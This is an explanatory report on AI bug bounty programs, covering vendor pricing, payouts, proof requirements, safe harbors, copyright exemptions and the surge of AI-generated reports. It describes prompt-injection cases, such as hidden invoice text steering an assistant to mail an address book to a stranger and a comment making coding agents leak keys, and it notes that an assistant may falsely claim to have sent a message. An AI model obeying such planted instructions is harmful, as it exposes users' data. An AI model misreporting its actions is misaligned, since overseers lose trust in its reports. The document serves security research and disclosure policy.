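Most vendors don't publish enough to show how they turn a flaw's severity into a payout. Of the 264 vendors Piao and colleagues studied, only 33, or one in eight, had a bounty program with public reward information for AI vulnerabilities. The rest had no paid program, ran a private one, didn't accept AI flaws or didn't publish the amounts.

| Pricing | Programs | Share of the 33 |
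|---|---|---|
| Same prices for AI and traditional flaws | 20 | 61% |
| AI flaws priced higher than most traditional flaws of similar severity | 9 | 27% |
| AI flaws priced lower | 4 | 12% |

The 20 programs with unified prices use the same severity levels and reward ranges for every flaw. This follows the outcome-based view, in which a flaw that exposes data earns the same reward however the attacker gets the data. It is also the easiest system to run, because a triager doesn't have to decide whether a flaw is an AI flaw before pricing it.

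The nine higher-paying vendors often describe their AI products as "core assets", so their payouts may reflect the product's importance more than any special difficulty of AI research. Ordinary web flaws in the same products might earn similar amounts. Even these vendors never offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe traditional flaw.

Piao and colleagues suggest that the four vendors with lower payouts may think AI flaws have less impact or are easier to discover. Both explanations are plausible, and a vendor could have both reasons. If many people can quickly find new ways to misdirect a chatbot, a vendor doesn't need to pay much to attract reports.

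Only 13 vendors price AI flaws separately, so the split between higher and lower pricing is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The study also predates OpenAI's Safety program, which would count as lower pricing because its maximum payout is a quarter of the ordinary base payout for a critical security flaw in a core product.

Of the 205 AI-related policy changes that Piao and colleagues traced, 36 concerned rewards, and these typically came after a vendor had set its program's scope. Microsoft made the most AI-specific changes, mainly to its reward criteria and amounts. A researcher who relies on an old price list may therefore misjudge a flaw's payout even if the scope hasn't changed.

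### What makes a flaw more valuable

The effect of greater damage on a payout is clearest when everything else stays the same. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026) reports that Google offers up to $750,000 for an attack that takes over a Pixel phone and its Titan M2 security chip without the user clicking anything. The maximum doubles to $1.5 million if the attack also has persistence, which means the attacker keeps control, for example after a restart.

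This is 75 times Google's highest base reward for an AI flaw. The gap reflects the skill an attack requires as well as the damage it can do. The Pixel attack requires a chain of separate exploits against hardware and software that Google has spent years hardening, while a prompt injection may need only one well-placed paragraph. Google's browser, Chrome, is a fairer comparison. Google pays up to $20,000 for some serious ways to escape Chrome's sandbox, the barrier that contains an attack on part of the browser, and the maximum base reward for hijacking a flagship AI product is the same.

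A product's importance has a smaller effect in Google's AI table, where an account-changing attack pays $5,000 more on a flagship product than on a standard one. OpenAI's 30% bonus for recent features can raise the payout even for a feature that has few users, because OpenAI wants researchers to examine it before it has many.

A flaw's payout can fall when AI tools make it easier to find, even if the flaw is just as dangerous. When Google revised its Android and Chrome rewards in spring 2026, it said it was prioritising "categories that remain more challenging for automated AI tooling to find." It ended bonuses for some attacks on the part of Chrome that processes web pages and shifted money toward more complex flaws.

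Google also raised its rewards within months. In October 2026 it quadrupled Chrome's base reward to $2,000 for memory corruption flaws, which let software read or change memory incorrectly. The new amounts also cover unevaluated reports that researchers had submitted after 30 April, according to Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026). That date almost exactly matches the spring revision, so Google may have concluded that its spring rewards were too low. Google said it wanted to learn which flaws are the most severe and hardest to find.

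### The cost of too many reports

A vendor has to check every report, so a large number of reports raises its costs even when few earn a reward. Suppose each report takes a triager an hour to check, at $100 an hour, and one report in 20 is valid. The vendor spends $2,000 on checking for each valid report, before paying any reward. If automated reports reduce the valid share to one in 100, that cost rises to $10,000, and a $500 reward becomes a small part of the total.

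Besides the fifteenfold rise in duplicates since 2023, Google says the average report it receives is now three times as long. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of flaws in the code, logic or design of its open-source projects, as Root.cz's *Google zastavil program odměn za nalezení chyb v open-source projektech* reported. Google said the vast majority of the automated reports were invalid. It still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws in those projects, and promised more information in early 2027. Curl, an open-source project for transferring data between computers, ended its rewards altogether in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many generated with AI.

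Vendors with more money can instead pay extra for proof. This is sensible if a demonstration is hard to fake and easy to check, because it rewards researchers for work a triager would otherwise do. OpenAI's 15% bonus adds as much as $4,500 to a $30,000 reward. Microsoft offers a stronger incentive, paying $18,000 more for a high-quality report of a Critical flaw than for a low-quality one. Clubic notes, however, that OpenAI did not explicitly present its new rewards as a response to unreliable AI-generated reports.

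Higher rewards may also attract more of the weak reports they are meant to discourage. Someone using an AI agent can send the same weak finding to twenty programs with almost no effort, and a larger possible reward gives them more reason to do so. A quality bonus doesn't prevent this, since the sender loses nothing when a vendor rejects the report. HackerOne's reputation penalties address this more directly.

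### Other buyers

Researchers can sometimes sell a flaw to an exploit broker instead of reporting it to the vendor. Brokers buy working attacks and resell them, often to governments. CyberExperts' *OpenAI’s Six-Figure Bug Bounty* argues that higher rewards make researchers more likely to report a flaw to OpenAI than to sell it, publish it or keep it to themselves. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that brokers offer much for flaws in AI products.

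An exploit for a hosted assistant could become worthless to a broker overnight. A broker's customer wants an attack that keeps working, and a phone exploit can keep working for months because many phones go unpatched that long. OpenAI can repair ChatGPT for everyone at once on its own servers, and it fixed Hacktron's flaw within 14 hours of the report. An exploit would be worth more if the vendor could only make the attack rarer, as with some prompt injections, or if the flaw were in software that users install themselves.

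For jailbreaks, 0DIN is a more visible alternative, though it pays much less than the leading vendors' private contests. Vendors also compete with each other for researchers' time. Punto Informatico called OpenAI's earlier rewards rather low compared with those of competitors, which may explain the November increase more simply than the threat of brokers does.

### Actual rewards are usually well below the maximum

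The advertised maximum is a poor estimate of what a researcher will earn. At one Google event for AI flaws, researchers earned $400,000 for 70 valid reports, or about $5,700 per report, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. The average for unsolicited reports is probably lower, because vendors often invite their best researchers to such events.

Whether a vendor calls a flaw "exceptional" can affect the payout more than the published range does. Punto Informatico says a flaw that exposes users' messages, for example, could earn a $100,000 base reward from OpenAI. It also reports that OpenAI paid Parameter Labs $5,000 for a flaw that let someone read private chats. The two flaws may have differed in how many chats they exposed or how easily an attacker could use them, but a researcher can't tell from OpenAI's published amounts what separates a $5,000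 flaw from a $100,000 one.

More actual payouts should become public in 2027, when Google starts publishing the reports that earned its larger rewards. These reports will help researchers see what counts as a top finding, but will be less useful for deciding whether an injection of modest severity is worth a week's work.

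## What must a researcher prove, and what may they do?

A payout depends heavily on how the vendor classifies a flaw, so a researcher has to prove what her attack does, how often it works and whom it harms. She also has to follow the program's rules of conduct while gathering that proof, and these demands sometimes conflict. For example, a hundred attempts give a better estimate of how often an attack works than ten do, but they put more load on the vendor's service and look more like abuse.

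### How much can ten attempts show?

OpenAI requires that a hijack of a user's agent work at least 50% of the time, but doesn't specify how many attempts a researcher must make. If the invoice attack works in five of ten attempts, it meets the threshold, but its true success rate could be much lower or higher. The 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests) runs from roughly 24% to 76%.

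More attempts narrow the range slowly. With 50 successes in 100, it still runs from 40% to 60%. The table shows how often a triager who requires success in at least half of her attempts would reach the wrong answer:

| Attempts | An attack that really works 40% of the time passes | An attack that really works 60% of the time fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 17% |
| 20 | 24% | 13% |
| 50 | 10% | 6% |
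| 100 | 3% | 2% |

The first kind of error is more common because a tie counts as a pass.

Running more attempts can make the result depend less on luck if the attack is fairly reliable, but it doesn't help much if the attack works only about half the time. If an attack works in 14 of 20 attempts, the confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%, so the true rate could still be slightly below the threshold. With the same success rate over 50 attempts, the interval is 56% to 81%, which is entirely above the threshold.

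These figures mean little if the researcher chose which attempts to report. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten. If she runs five batches of ten and reports only the best one, her chance of reaching the threshold rises to about 56%. She should decide on the number of attempts beforehand and report every failure. Each attempt should start in a new chat, because an assistant that has followed an instruction once may be more likely to do so again. She should also vary what the customer types. An attack that works when the customer asks for a summary may fail when the customer asks how much is owed, and the triager may not use the same wording as the researcher.

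Other vendors set vaguer standards that may be stricter. Piao and colleagues quote Meta's exclusion of issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced", which could rule out an attack that works 60% of the time. They also quote Microsoft's description of altered inputs that lead to a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". If Microsoft applied that literally, an attack would have to produce the same output every time, which few attacks on a language model could do.

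A vendor may also accept a flaw it normally excludes if the researcher provides good proof. Piao and colleagues identify nine vendors as the most active in supporting AI reports. Five of them make exceptions when the researcher demonstrates harm, and four do so when the flaw is reproducible or the proof of concept is strong.

### What a strong report contains

The vendor's staff need enough detail to recreate the researcher's test. Developers who advised on *FLARE-AI* said they need the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it and, because laws differ between countries, her location. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. The same hidden text may succeed in one setup and fail in another.

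Most of the 12 reporting systems that *FLARE-AI* compares ask only for the model's name or leave an open box for everything else. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. A short form is less of a burden, but the researcher then has to know what to add. For the invoice attack, she should send:

- the product, the model and its version, the app or website she used, her country, and the time of each attempt
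- the settings, including which tools the assistant could use and whether it could send mail without asking
- the invoice file with its hidden text, and the exact words the customer typed
- full transcripts of successful and failed attempts, including the commands the assistant sent to its tools
- the number of attempts and successes
- the email that reached the supplier's mailbox, with the address book from her second test account
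- a proposed fix, such as a confirmation step before the assistant writes to a new address

The email is the most important evidence because an assistant can claim to have sent a message without sending one. A screenshot of the chat would show the false claim, but the supplier's mailbox would not contain the email. The researcher can prove the leak without exposing real people's details if she fills the second account's address book with invented names.

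Three of the nine supportive vendors ask for a proposed fix in their submission guidelines, according to Piao and colleagues. A researcher outside the company can't know all the side effects of a change, so a triager shouldn't expect a finished design. But the researcher's proposal shows that the problem has a specific remedy, which OpenAI looks for in its safety program when a flaw falls outside the listed categories.

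A researcher should also say whether she has published the attack or plans to do so soon. According to *FLARE-AI*, the organizations that receive reports say they need this information to decide which to handle first, yet only two of the 12 reporting systems include this question. Those two belong to Google and CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure.

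Some evidence, such as child sexual abuse material produced by an image generator, doesn't belong in a report because it may be illegal for the researcher to possess or submit it. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database has guidance on this in its form, though Google directs researchers to a separate process for illegal content.

### When two reports describe one weakness

Under HackerOne's approach to duplicates, two reports may count as one if a single fix would resolve both. Suppose two researchers each get an AI assistant to email strangers, one by hiding an instruction in white text on an invoice and the other by hiding it in the file's properties. Requiring confirmation before the assistant emails strangers would stop both attacks, so the later report would be a duplicate. But if the vendor only strips white text from invoices, the second attack still works and needs its own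 fix. Whether the later report is a duplicate can therefore depend on a fix the vendor may not have chosen yet.

The second researcher has a better case if she explains why the obvious fix wouldn't stop her attack. For example, a confirmation step for email wouldn't help if her hidden text makes the assistant put the address book into a web link. Vendors keep reports of unfixed flaws confidential, so she usually can't compare her report with the earlier one and has to trust the triager's decision or ask for an explanation.

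When a flaw affects several companies' products, the researcher has to fill in a different form for each company, because none of them will routinely forward her report to the others. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Its tool lets a researcher write one report, with six required fields, and send it to several recipients. A researcher who reports to several companies may also earn more than one reward, as Guan did when he reported his attack on coding agents to Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

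### When an update removes the flaw before triage

A vendor may update its model after receiving a report but before checking it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover this situation. A strict triager who can't reproduce the attack on the updated model would reject the report. It would be fairer to ask whether the flaw existed when the researcher reported it, since a flaw that an update removes by accident may return. Google's staff have seen flaws disappear after a change in tuning and later come back.

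The researcher's best protection against a model update is the record she made before it. The vendor can compare her dated transcripts with its own logs, or repeat the test on the older version if it still has a copy. After the update, she should run the same test again instead of assuming the flaw is gone. If the success rate has fallen from 70% to 20%, the attack no longer meets OpenAI's threshold, but it can still do harm.

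The test model in Anthropic's jailbreak program matches the company's most advanced system, so it may change while a researcher is still developing her attack. An upgrade could undo weeks of work before she has anything to report.

### What the researcher may do while testing

Piao and colleagues report that 73% of the policies that mention AI contain rules of engagement, which describe how researchers may test, compared with 39% of the others. These rules can be very broad. One vendor prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems". This clearly prohibits flooding a chatbot with so many requests that customers can't use it, but it is less clear whether it prohibits planting a false instruction in the memory of the researcher's own assistant.

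The safest approach is for researchers to own everything they use in a test. In the invoice example, the researcher controls both accounts and the mailbox that receives the stolen data. If she unexpectedly reaches a real customer's records, she should stop and tell the vendor, because one record is enough to prove the flaw. Anthropic also wants to know which accounts belong to researchers, so participants in its jailbreak program must open theirs with a HackerOne email alias. They may use the free test model only for authorized red teaming.

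Limits on how much load a test may put on a system can make some flaws hard to prove. OpenAI's safety program accepts reports of an agent doing something forbidden on OpenAI's website "at scale", but a researcher who demonstrates this fully may cause the harm she is reporting. She could show that the agent can repeat the action 20 times without being blocked, then ask OpenAI before trying 2,000. If her test passes through another company's server, that company's terms apply too.

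Programs often restrict automated testing because scanners send a lot of traffic and produce many unverified results. Read literally, such a rule might also ban a short script that repeats one attack 50 times to give triagers the evidence of reliability they want, so a researcher should ask before running one. AI agents that search for flaws on their own pose another problem, because their operator may not know in advance what they will try. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a page from a security tool's documentation, argues that such an agent now has to satisfy a written conduct policy as well as find bugs. None of the research papers on these agents that its writers had read addressed this requirement.

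A researcher may also have to disclose any help from AI. Piao and colleagues found that two of the nine most supportive vendors address researchers' use of AI, and quoted a rule that anyone who used AI to create a report must disclose it. Researchers may still use AI under this rule, but disclosure alerts the triager to check the steps before trusting a polished description. The vendor has no reliable way to enforce the rule.

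Of the policies that mention AI, 38% restrict who may participate, often because of export controls or the researcher's country.

### What the researcher may publish

A researcher should read the publication rules before she starts, because by joining a program she may give up the right to describe what she finds. Only 56% of policies that mention AI include disclosure guidelines, barely more than the 50% of other policies that do. Vendors with AI rules more often commit to a timetable for replying to reports (65%, compared with 31%), but the timetable doesn't set when the researcher may publish.

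Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak program sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose the test questions, the other participants' names, information about the models they tested, or details of the safeguards. They also need permission to publish any jailbreak from the program, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them.

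Some of this secrecy is justified, because a technique that extracts biological weapons information from one company's model may work on another's. Publishing it could therefore be dangerous even after Anthropic has fixed the problem in its own model. This reasoning applies less clearly to general findings about how well a safeguard works. A university researcher who needs to publish might reasonably decide that a chance of $35,000 isn't worth giving up a paper. By contrast, the researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT told OpenAI about their attack and published it after 90 days.

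### What a safe harbor promises

Testing someone else's computer can be illegal even when the tester means well. A safe harbor reduces this risk. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* describes it as an organization's clear statement that it considers good-faith security research authorized and protected from its own legal action. Authorization matters because anti-hacking laws usually depend on whether the tester had permission. The statement may also help the company under privacy laws by distinguishing a researcher's access to customer data during a permitted test from a data breach.

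IBM (2025) defines good-faith research as accessing a computer solely to test or investigate a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of that kind of device or service. The invoice test fits this definition well. She would lose the protection if she copied real customers' address books and demanded money for their return. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* gives extortion as an example of research not done in good faith. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline cases before testing.

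The promise binds only the organization that makes it. If the researcher's test also reaches a connector that another company runs, that company can still sue her. The promise doesn't bind prosecutors either. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reported. That policy doesn't protect researchers from prosecution in other countries.

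Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. If these shares apply to all 168 vendors with a policy of some kind, about 54 offer a safe harbor, or roughly a fifth of the 264 vendors in the study. Companies with long, careful policies are more likely to cover both subjects, while many of the policies without AI rules are little more than a contact address, so the gap doesn't mean that writing AI rules leads a vendor to protect researchers.

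Even the 67% figure may overstate the protection for AI research, because it counts policies that have a safe harbor without measuring what each one covers. For example, a definition like IBM's may not protect a researcher who tests whether a bank's chatbot gives worse advice to customers with foreign names, because she isn't investigating a security flaw in the usual sense. Compliance rules often don't help her work out the legal risk. Of the policies without AI rules, 36% require researchers to obey the law, but three quarters of these don't name any particular law.

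### A safe harbor for safety research

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue for closing this gap. They note that Congress encourages companies to offer bounties and legal protection for security research, but not yet for AI safety research. They also say that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws.

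A vendor can stop a research project by banning the researcher's account, even if it never sues. To test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a researcher has to make them, and the vendor's monitoring may not distinguish her from someone who wants the answers. Protection for safety research therefore needs to cover account access as well as legal action, because a promise not to sue doesn't restore a closed account. A vendor would still need a way to recognise genuine researchers, since otherwise any banned user could claim to have been doing research.

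HackerOne (2026) has since offered companies a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced on 20 January 2026. HackerOne describes it as clear authorization and legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. According to CyberScoop, the framework covers AI safety and unintended behaviours and outputs, so the researcher testing the bank's chatbot would have a much better claim to protection. But HackerOne can't grant permission to test another company's model, so the company that owns the model has to adopt the safe harbor itself.

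Anthropic partly solves the access problem by giving accepted participants a test model and permission to attack it. This suits people searching for universal biological jailbreaks, but it doesn't give permission to people outside the program who want to study bias or false medical advice.

### The copyright exemption

American copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally makes it unlawful to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, as the U.S. Copyright Office explains. Software can be copyrighted, so a researcher who gets past an AI system's controls might seem to break this rule. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's recommendation.

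Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI platforms, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Klyman and Longpre supported an exemption on behalf of a group of academic researchers. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that they and an industry group told the Copyright Office in August 2024 that the exemption should cover good-faith research into whether AI is trustworthy, not only research into security or safety. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, also sided with the researchers.

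The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office, had concluded that the problems came from companies' control over their online platforms, not from section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the researchers had not provided enough evidence that the law deterred their work. Perlmutter's reasoning fits the concern about account bans, which a copyright exemption wouldn't prevent.

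In its refusal, the Copyright Office indicated that common techniques, such as prompt injection and jailbreak prompts, don't violate section 1201 by themselves, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. A researcher threatened under this law for typing an unusual prompt therefore has a good response. Security Magazine cautioned that other techniques might still violate section 1201.

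An older exemption for good-faith security research remains in force and appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*. On 28 October 2026, the Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider after opponents objected. Renewal would extend the security research exemption until October 2030. The Office is also considering ten classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* doesn't name all ten, so it is unclear whether they include AI research. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March.

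## Do these programs find the flaws that cause harm?

Bug bounty programs find some of the flaws that cause harm. Anthropic, Google and GitHub, for example, all paid Guan for showing that a stranger's comment could make their coding tools reveal secret keys. But vendors mostly publish how many reports they rewarded and how much they paid, and these figures don't measure how much harm the programs prevented. Many of the AI harms reported in the news involve biased, toxic or false output, which few vendors accept in their programs.

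### What vendors have paid

By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, SecurityWeek reported. Most of this money seems to have gone to researchers at an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, who filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. MediaPost puts the rewards for the first year of Google's AI bounties at $55,000. These two amounts add up to more than $430,000, and the figures come from separate announcements that may not count the same reports. Still, they suggest that Google spent far more on the Tokyo event than on its standing bounty program.

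The total later rose to more than $890,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes all of it to that year's payouts from the AI program. TechRadar attributes only $350,000 to the program and the full $890,000 to all AI-related flaws. TechRadar's account is more plausible because Google opened the dedicated program only in October. Either way, AI flaws accounted for at most about 5% of the $17.1 million that Google paid researchers in 2025. Google paid about four times as much for flaws in Chrome.

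OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty has a longer series of counts:

| Date | Reports rewarded so far | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, a day after launch | 14 | $1,287.50 |
| Mid-June 2023 | 50 | About $786 |
| March 2025 | 209 | Not given |
| 26 March 2026 | 409 | Not given |
| A few days later | 417 | $590.95 over three months |

The figures come from Fortune (2023), The Record, eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* and Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. One $6,500 reward raised the first average, since most early rewards were between $200 and $300.

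OpenAI rewarded almost as many reports in the program's third year as in its first two years combined. It raised its maximum reward to $100,000 at the start of the third year, but this had little effect on the typical payment. At about 200 rewards a year, OpenAI would pay around 50 in three months. At an average of $590.95, these would total less than $30,000, so it is very unlikely that anyone earned the maximum in early 2026.

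According to Quinn, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had paid for two reports within days of its launch, at an average of $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted six rewards in all and a recent average of $250, the program's minimum. The post dates the program to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, so its account of the program's history may be unreliable. According to the post, the most likely explanation for the low count is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but few researchers may have known about the program, or OpenAI may have been interpreting its rules narrowly to save money.

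The number of refused reports would help distinguish between these explanations. If researchers sent 1,000 reports and OpenAI rewarded six, outsiders would have reason to examine the rules and the triage. If researchers sent only 20, the program probably needed more participants.

### What the counts leave out

OpenAI's 409 rewards came from its Security Bug Bounty, which covers accounts, websites and other software and has long excluded most model behaviour, so the total is not a count of AI flaws. It also gives every rewarded flaw equal weight, whether the flaw lets a researcher open someone else's invoice by changing a digit in a web address or take over thousands of accounts.

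Google's first-year figures are unusual because they include an outcome. About one in six of the roughly 150 reports led to an improvement, so Google paid $55,000 for about 25 improvements, or $2,200 each. That is cheap if even a few of them stopped a serious attack, but all 25 could have been small changes to a filter. The figures also don't show whether the attacks still worked with different wording.

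Totals also can't show how many flaws remain. Vendors could estimate this from duplicate reports, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one group of researchers finds 40 flaws in an assistant and a second group finds 30, including 10 that the first group also found. The second group has found a quarter of the first group's flaws, so it has probably found about a quarter of all the flaws. That puts the total at around 120, of which the two groups have found 60. The estimate assumes that the groups search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both groups use the same AI tool, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low.

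### Reported harms and rewarded flaws

Piao and colleagues compared vendors' rules with the harm that AI systems do, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. They started with 1,130 incidents recorded up to December 2024. After they removed duplicates and kept only incidents linked to vendors whose policies they had studied, 320 incidents involving 47 vendors remained. They sorted these incidents and the flaws named in the policies into the same risk categories, developed by researchers at MIT.

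Discrimination and toxicity made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation another 15%. Only 5% of vendors accept reports about such content. Vendors such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft give considerable attention to model theft and adversarial examples, but these accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

In Piao and colleagues' figures, discrimination, toxicity and misinformation account for 41% of public incidents, which is less than the majority they claim for content safety. Elsewhere they give 47% for toxic content and false information alone, which is inconsistent because these are only parts of the categories that total 41%. Attacks on AI systems and failures from a lack of capability or robustness made up 29% of incidents, and privacy violations 11%, so technical and privacy problems together were about as common as content problems. Some of those technical failures would not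 earn a reward either, because when a system simply does its job badly, there is no attacker and perhaps no specific fix.

Academic security research has a similar technical emphasis. More than half of the papers in the study, which came from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024, concerned attacks on models, such as adversarial examples, poisoned training data and model extraction. The study's summary gives the number of papers as 260, but its method section gives 359. The choice of security conferences makes this emphasis likely, since researchers who study discrimination by AI systems often publish elsewhere.

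Vendors also added AI flaws to their rules only after researchers had described them. Academic researchers first published a model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which became widely known after ChatGPT appeared. A late rule doesn't prove that a vendor ignored the problem, because its general security rules may already have covered model theft.

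The incident database is a poor measure of how much each kind of flaw matters. It depends heavily on news coverage, and a chatbot's racist answer is easier to report on than a quiet data theft. Some attackers are never caught, and a company may not know that someone has copied its model. The study also doesn't weight incidents by severity, so one embarrassing answer can count as much as a leak affecting thousands of people.

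A successful bounty program would reduce the number of incidents in the categories it covers. If researchers find ways to steal a model before criminals do, few thefts will appear in the database, and the bounties could wrongly appear to target a minor risk. The study compares categories and doesn't trace incidents to flaws that someone could have reported, so it can't show whether this happened. Its data also end before EchoLeak and the other agent attacks of 2025 and 2026.

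The comparison does support the narrower criticism that people report many harms from AI content, but an outside researcher who finds the same problem before it makes the news often has no program that will accept her report.

### A route for flaws outside security

*FLARE-AI* proposes such a route. The paper defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition doesn't require an attack or that anyone has been harmed yet, so a bank's chatbot that gives worse advice to customers with foreign names would count as having a flaw.

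One argument for a common reporting system is that the current ones are hard to use. In conversations for the paper, many people who study AI flaws didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel applied to a particular flaw. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The paper suggests that this confusion adds to the number of jailbreaks people post on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Only three of the 12 reporting systems surveyed let people report anonymously.

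FLARE-AI takes a reporter through eight steps. She first answers questions that classify the problem, and the form then shows only the fields that apply, between 17 and 30. The system produces a report in a standard format that other organizations' software can read. She can download the report and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI send it to several developers, coordination centres and incident databases at once. In the bank example, the company that built the model, the bank and a database that tracks discrimination could all receive the report. CERT, MITRE and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, worked on the system. The 49 experts who advised on it included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

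A shared form doesn't oblige anyone to fix the chatbot, and sending one report to many places is dangerous if the report contains a working jailbreak for weapons information. But the form would create a record that others could use. If the bank received 40 similar complaints about different branches or products, it could see a pattern that no single complaint would prove.

Google replies that a reward program is the wrong format for content issues. According to SecurityWeek, it told researchers that the program's main goal is to encourage reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse and to provide "timely, valuable rewards". OpenAI has long objected that such problems aren't discrete bugs. These are good reasons not to pay a fixed price for each biased answer. A vendor can pay once for a missing permission check and close the report, but reducing bias may take thousands of examples and months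 of work.

This response concerns payment, but *FLARE-AI* is mainly about reporting. Even if a bounty doesn't suit the bank chatbot's bias, a vendor could still give the researcher a reference number, a reply and permission to test. A feedback button may provide none of these. OpenAI's case-by-case rewards for flaws outside its listed categories partly address this gap.

Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track content issues through a dedicated channel and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm, but they also stop short of asking vendors to put these issues in scope. They separately suggest that companies building products on someone else's model forward relevant reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use. This would cost much less than a bounty and would help in the bank example, where the researcher may not know who trained the model.

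### Fixes that nobody announces

A vendor can reward a report and fix the flaw without telling the public. Guan's attacks on the three coding tools, for example, led to rewards but no advisories or CVE entries. The public knows about these flaws because Guan published his own account. If he had signed a confidentiality agreement like the ones in the jailbreak programs, there might be no public record of the flaws.

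Vendors sometimes have a good reason not to publish the details of an attack. If a fix only makes the attack succeed less often, the details may help someone find a variation that still works. But a vendor can tell programmers which versions of a coding tool are unsafe without explaining the attack.

Other vendors have published AI flaws without apparent difficulty. Cursor issued a public advisory about the prompt injection flaw in its agent, and Microsoft issued one about EchoLeak.

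Fixing flaws without disclosing them also distorts the evidence about bounty programs. Piao and colleagues warn that technical flaws may be missing from the incident database because vendors "quietly fixed" them. A program that privately finds and repairs many dangerous flaws can therefore appear to achieve very little. Companies with similar products also can't check for a weakness they have never heard of. Google's plan to publish its larger rewarded reports will only partly solve these problems.

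### The flood of AI-generated reports

The best-known programs to close because of AI-generated reports paid for flaws in ordinary software. Curl, a data transfer project, ended its rewards in January 2026 after receiving seven AI-generated reports within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, its lead maintainer, said he wanted to "reduce the noise". The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, paused new reports after a surge in AI-assisted research, SecurityWeek reported. Intel has also suspended a program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, but it hasn't confirmed that AI-generated reports were the reason.

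In March 2026 Google complained of reports to its open-source program with invented explanations of how to trigger a bug, and began to require "higher-quality proof", according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). This evidently didn't solve the problem, because on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source code until at least early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* adds that some of these flaws may still qualify through Google's cloud program if they affect its cloud products.

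The open-source program paid out more than $327,000 in 2025. The freeze did not close Google's separate AI program, but that program's workload might increase because Google advised researchers to look for flaws under its other programs. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had spent much of the year praising AI for making bug hunting faster and easier.

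Open-source projects are probably the easiest targets for this kind of reporting. Anyone can download the code, ask a model to look for bugs and submit its answer without running anything. Testing an AI assistant usually takes an account, a prepared email or document and repeated conversations with a live service, although an agent can now do much of this.

### Too many real flaws

Some of the reports are true. Tom's Hardware reported that Linux maintainers said they were "completely overwhelmed" after AI-assisted researchers helped push the number of vulnerabilities to a record 2,000 per release. Microsoft's monthly security updates fixed 79 flaws in March 2026 and 966 in September, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). Microsoft began using Mythos, an Anthropic model, around when this increase started.

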